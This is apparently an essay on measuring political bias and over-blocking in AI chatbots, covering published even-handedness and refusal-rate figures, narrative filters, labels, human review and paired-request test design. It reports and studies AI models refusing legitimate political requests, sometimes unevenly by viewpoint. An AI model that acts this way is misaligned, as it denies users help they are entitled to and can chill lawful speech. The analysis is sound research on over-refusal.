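In November 2025, Anthropic released results from a test that uses paired political prompts to measure whether models engage equally with both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4.

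The differences among the top four models are too small to mean much, particularly since a Claude model did the grading, and all six models are more than a year old. The more lasting lesson is that even-handedness and over-blocking are separate quantities. A model that refused every political request would treat both sides alike. A 5% refusal rate means about 135 refusals across the 2,700 prompts in the 1,350 pairs, and those could be split equally between left and right or fall almost entirely on one side.

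In October 2025, OpenAI tested its models for political bias by asking them about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It looked for five kinds of bias, including refusals without a good reason and one-sided coverage. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias.

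That last figure can make political bias look rarer than it is, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased and OpenAI's estimate would still be correct. A company that wants to show how it treats political speech should report biased answers as a share of political requests.

Comparing only the American left and right can also miss larger gaps, such as the one Liu and colleagues found between requests set in China and those set in a foreign democracy. A model could treat the American left and right equally and still refuse legitimate requests from a Chinese dissident.

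These tests cover models with their ordinary training, which mostly try to help with political writing. None of them measures what happens when a developer turns on a filter for a particular narrative. A filter against the narrative that aid to Ukraine is futile would be a separate program, so a model's good score for even-handedness would not measure the filter's effects.

### Objections to blocking by narrative

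Such a filter would clearly be viewpoint discrimination, which means restricting speech because of its position. People who think aid can still win the war could get help with an essay, while people who think it can't would be refused. A claim list is less open to this objection, because a forged contract is forged whichever side it helps. But its compilers can still focus on one side's falsehoods, so the list may be biased even if every entry is correct.

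Vagueness is a separate problem. The Oversight Board judged Meta's rules by a test from international human rights law, under which a restriction on expression must be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. A user could follow the rule "Do not claim that social distancing is a way to install 5G equipment" but would have to guess what "Do not suggest that vaccines are unsafe in sensational terms" prohibits. A rule against promoting a hostile state's narratives would be even harder to follow, since most people don't know what those narratives are.

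People who cannot tell what a rule prohibits may also avoid speech that it allows. For example, a student who fears losing an account may not ask an AI for the best arguments against military aid. This chilling effect produces no refusals to count or deleted posts to appeal, so a company could mistake it for a lack of interest in the subject.

A common reply is that private services may set their own rules. ProMarket's *What's in the Twitter Files* (2023) notes that, according to legal experts, the First Amendment restricts only the government. Lowenthal answers that officials may not get a private organisation to do what the Constitution forbids them to do themselves. So a list of forbidden narratives would raise a constitutional question if a security agency supplied it and pressed an AI developer to use it, but probably not if it came from the developer's own staff.

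A company's rule can be bad even if the company has the right to set it. Meta is free to moderate as it likes, but the Oversight Board held it to human rights standards because Meta had publicly committed to them. Competition helps to some extent, because someone refused by one chatbot can try another, but it doesn't help if all the large developers use the same list of narratives.

Refusal by a chatbot also does less damage in one respect than Facebook's removal of a post, which took away the writer's place to publish it. The user can still write the text and post it. Losing the model's help is a minor inconvenience for a fluent writer but a greater loss for someone who is arguing in a second language or has a disability that makes writing difficult, and these users may depend on the model most.

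### Warnings, context and review

A company can avoid much of this harm by responding to a suspected narrative with something milder than refusal, such as a label. DiResta argues in *The Many Lies of Andrew Lowenthal* that labels are a platform's own counterspeech and therefore not censorship. A user who disagrees with a label can ignore it, and labeling a legitimate post does far less harm than removing it.

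How well labels work depends on the kind. Meta automatically attached neutral labels to posts about COVID-19, with a link to reliable information and no judgement of the post. In a global experiment, it showed these labels to one group of users without limit, to a second at most once every three days, to a third at most once every 30 days, and to a fourth not at all. The Oversight Board reports no statistically significant difference between the groups in how common misinformation was. Meta then stopped using the labels.

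Warnings about specific posts seem to have had more effect. When fact-checkers had rated a post false or altered, Meta covered it with a screen that users could click away. Only 10% of Facebook users did so, compared with 43% of Instagram users, but there was no control group. The warnings also required somebody to check the claim first, so they were a milder way of targeting individual claims, not an alternative to it.

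Adding context to a chatbot's answers helps less when the user intends to deceive. A note that deaths after vaccination are rare may correct a worried patient's impression, but someone running an influence operation will delete it before publishing the text. Developers can add such notes to protect users, but they shouldn't count on the notes to stop influence operations.

Human review avoids automatic refusals, but only if there are enough reviewers. Meta told the Board that its fact-checkers never reached the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue. A narrative filter would produce a similar backlog because, when influence operations are rare, almost everything it flags is innocent. Reviewers would need to start with accounts that also show signs of deception, such as one user writing as several invented people. Review also intrudes on innocent users, since somebody reads their political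 drafts, but they can keep working while it happens.

### How to measure over-blocking

Paired requests are the simplest way to check for bias. The two requests in each pair should ask for the same task, length and tone, and differ only in the side they take. In a hypothetical test with 500 pairs about military aid, a model answers both requests in 460 pairs and refuses both in 10. It refuses only the request opposing aid in 25 pairs, and only the request supporting aid in 5.

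| Invented test, 500 pairs | Opponents of aid | Supporters of aid |
|---|---|---|
| Refused together with the other side | 10 | 10 |
| Refused alone | 25 | 5 |
| Refusal rate | 7% | 3% |

The 30 pairs in which the model refused only one side are the evidence of unequal treatment. If the model treated both sides alike, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The refusal rates matter too, because a developer could remove the gap by making the model refuse supporters more often, which would make treatment more equal but block more legitimate speech.

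Paired requests can give misleading results if one side needs a false statement to make its case. A model that declines to write that vaccines contain microchips, but agrees to write that they don't, is not showing political bias. Testers should therefore build both requests from opinions or accurate facts. They could test false claims separately, using some falsehoods that favour each side.

A second test should use sincere opinions that happen to share a hostile state's storyline, because a narrative filter is most likely to fail on these. The filter would easily pass uncontested facts like those in InfoOps Bench. For the futility narrative, testers could collect parliamentary speeches, letters to newspapers and columns by military analysts, ask the model to help write similar texts, and compare the results with propaganda of similar length and tone. The test set should also contain accurate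 news that supports the storyline, such as a report on a failed offensive.

The test would also show how often sincere and hostile texts are so alike that a filter must block both or allow both. That figure would be more useful to a developer than an average score over easy cases.

Developers should also publish the percentage of legitimate requests that their filters wrongly flag for each viewpoint. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 legitimate requests from supporters of aid and 50 of 1,000 from opponents. That is 1% of supporters' requests and 5% of opponents' requests, but a company that published only the totals could claim that the filter is harder on supporters, because they account for two thirds of the false alarms. The uneven false alarms in *TeleTwin* showed that the groups should not be limited to left and right.

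The developer would also need a large sample for each viewpoint. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 legitimate requests with no false alarms.

Tests written in advance will miss some errors, so developers also need to check real decisions. Appeals are a poor guide because many people never appeal, and reviewers apply the same rule that caused the error. A better method is to have people with different political views judge a random sample of refused or flagged requests without knowing what the filter decided. A sample of allowed requests would show what the filter missed. Developers could also look for signs that refusals deter users by checking whether they stop asking about a subject after being refused, though some will have left for other reasons.

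Finally, when a company drops a rule against a specific claim, it can easily find the posts that the rule blocked. When Facebook took the claim about a man-made virus off its list, it could have searched its records for every post it had removed under that entry, published the number and restored the posts. If a company instead revised a rule against a narrative, somebody would have to reread the blocked texts and decide which ones the new definition still covers.
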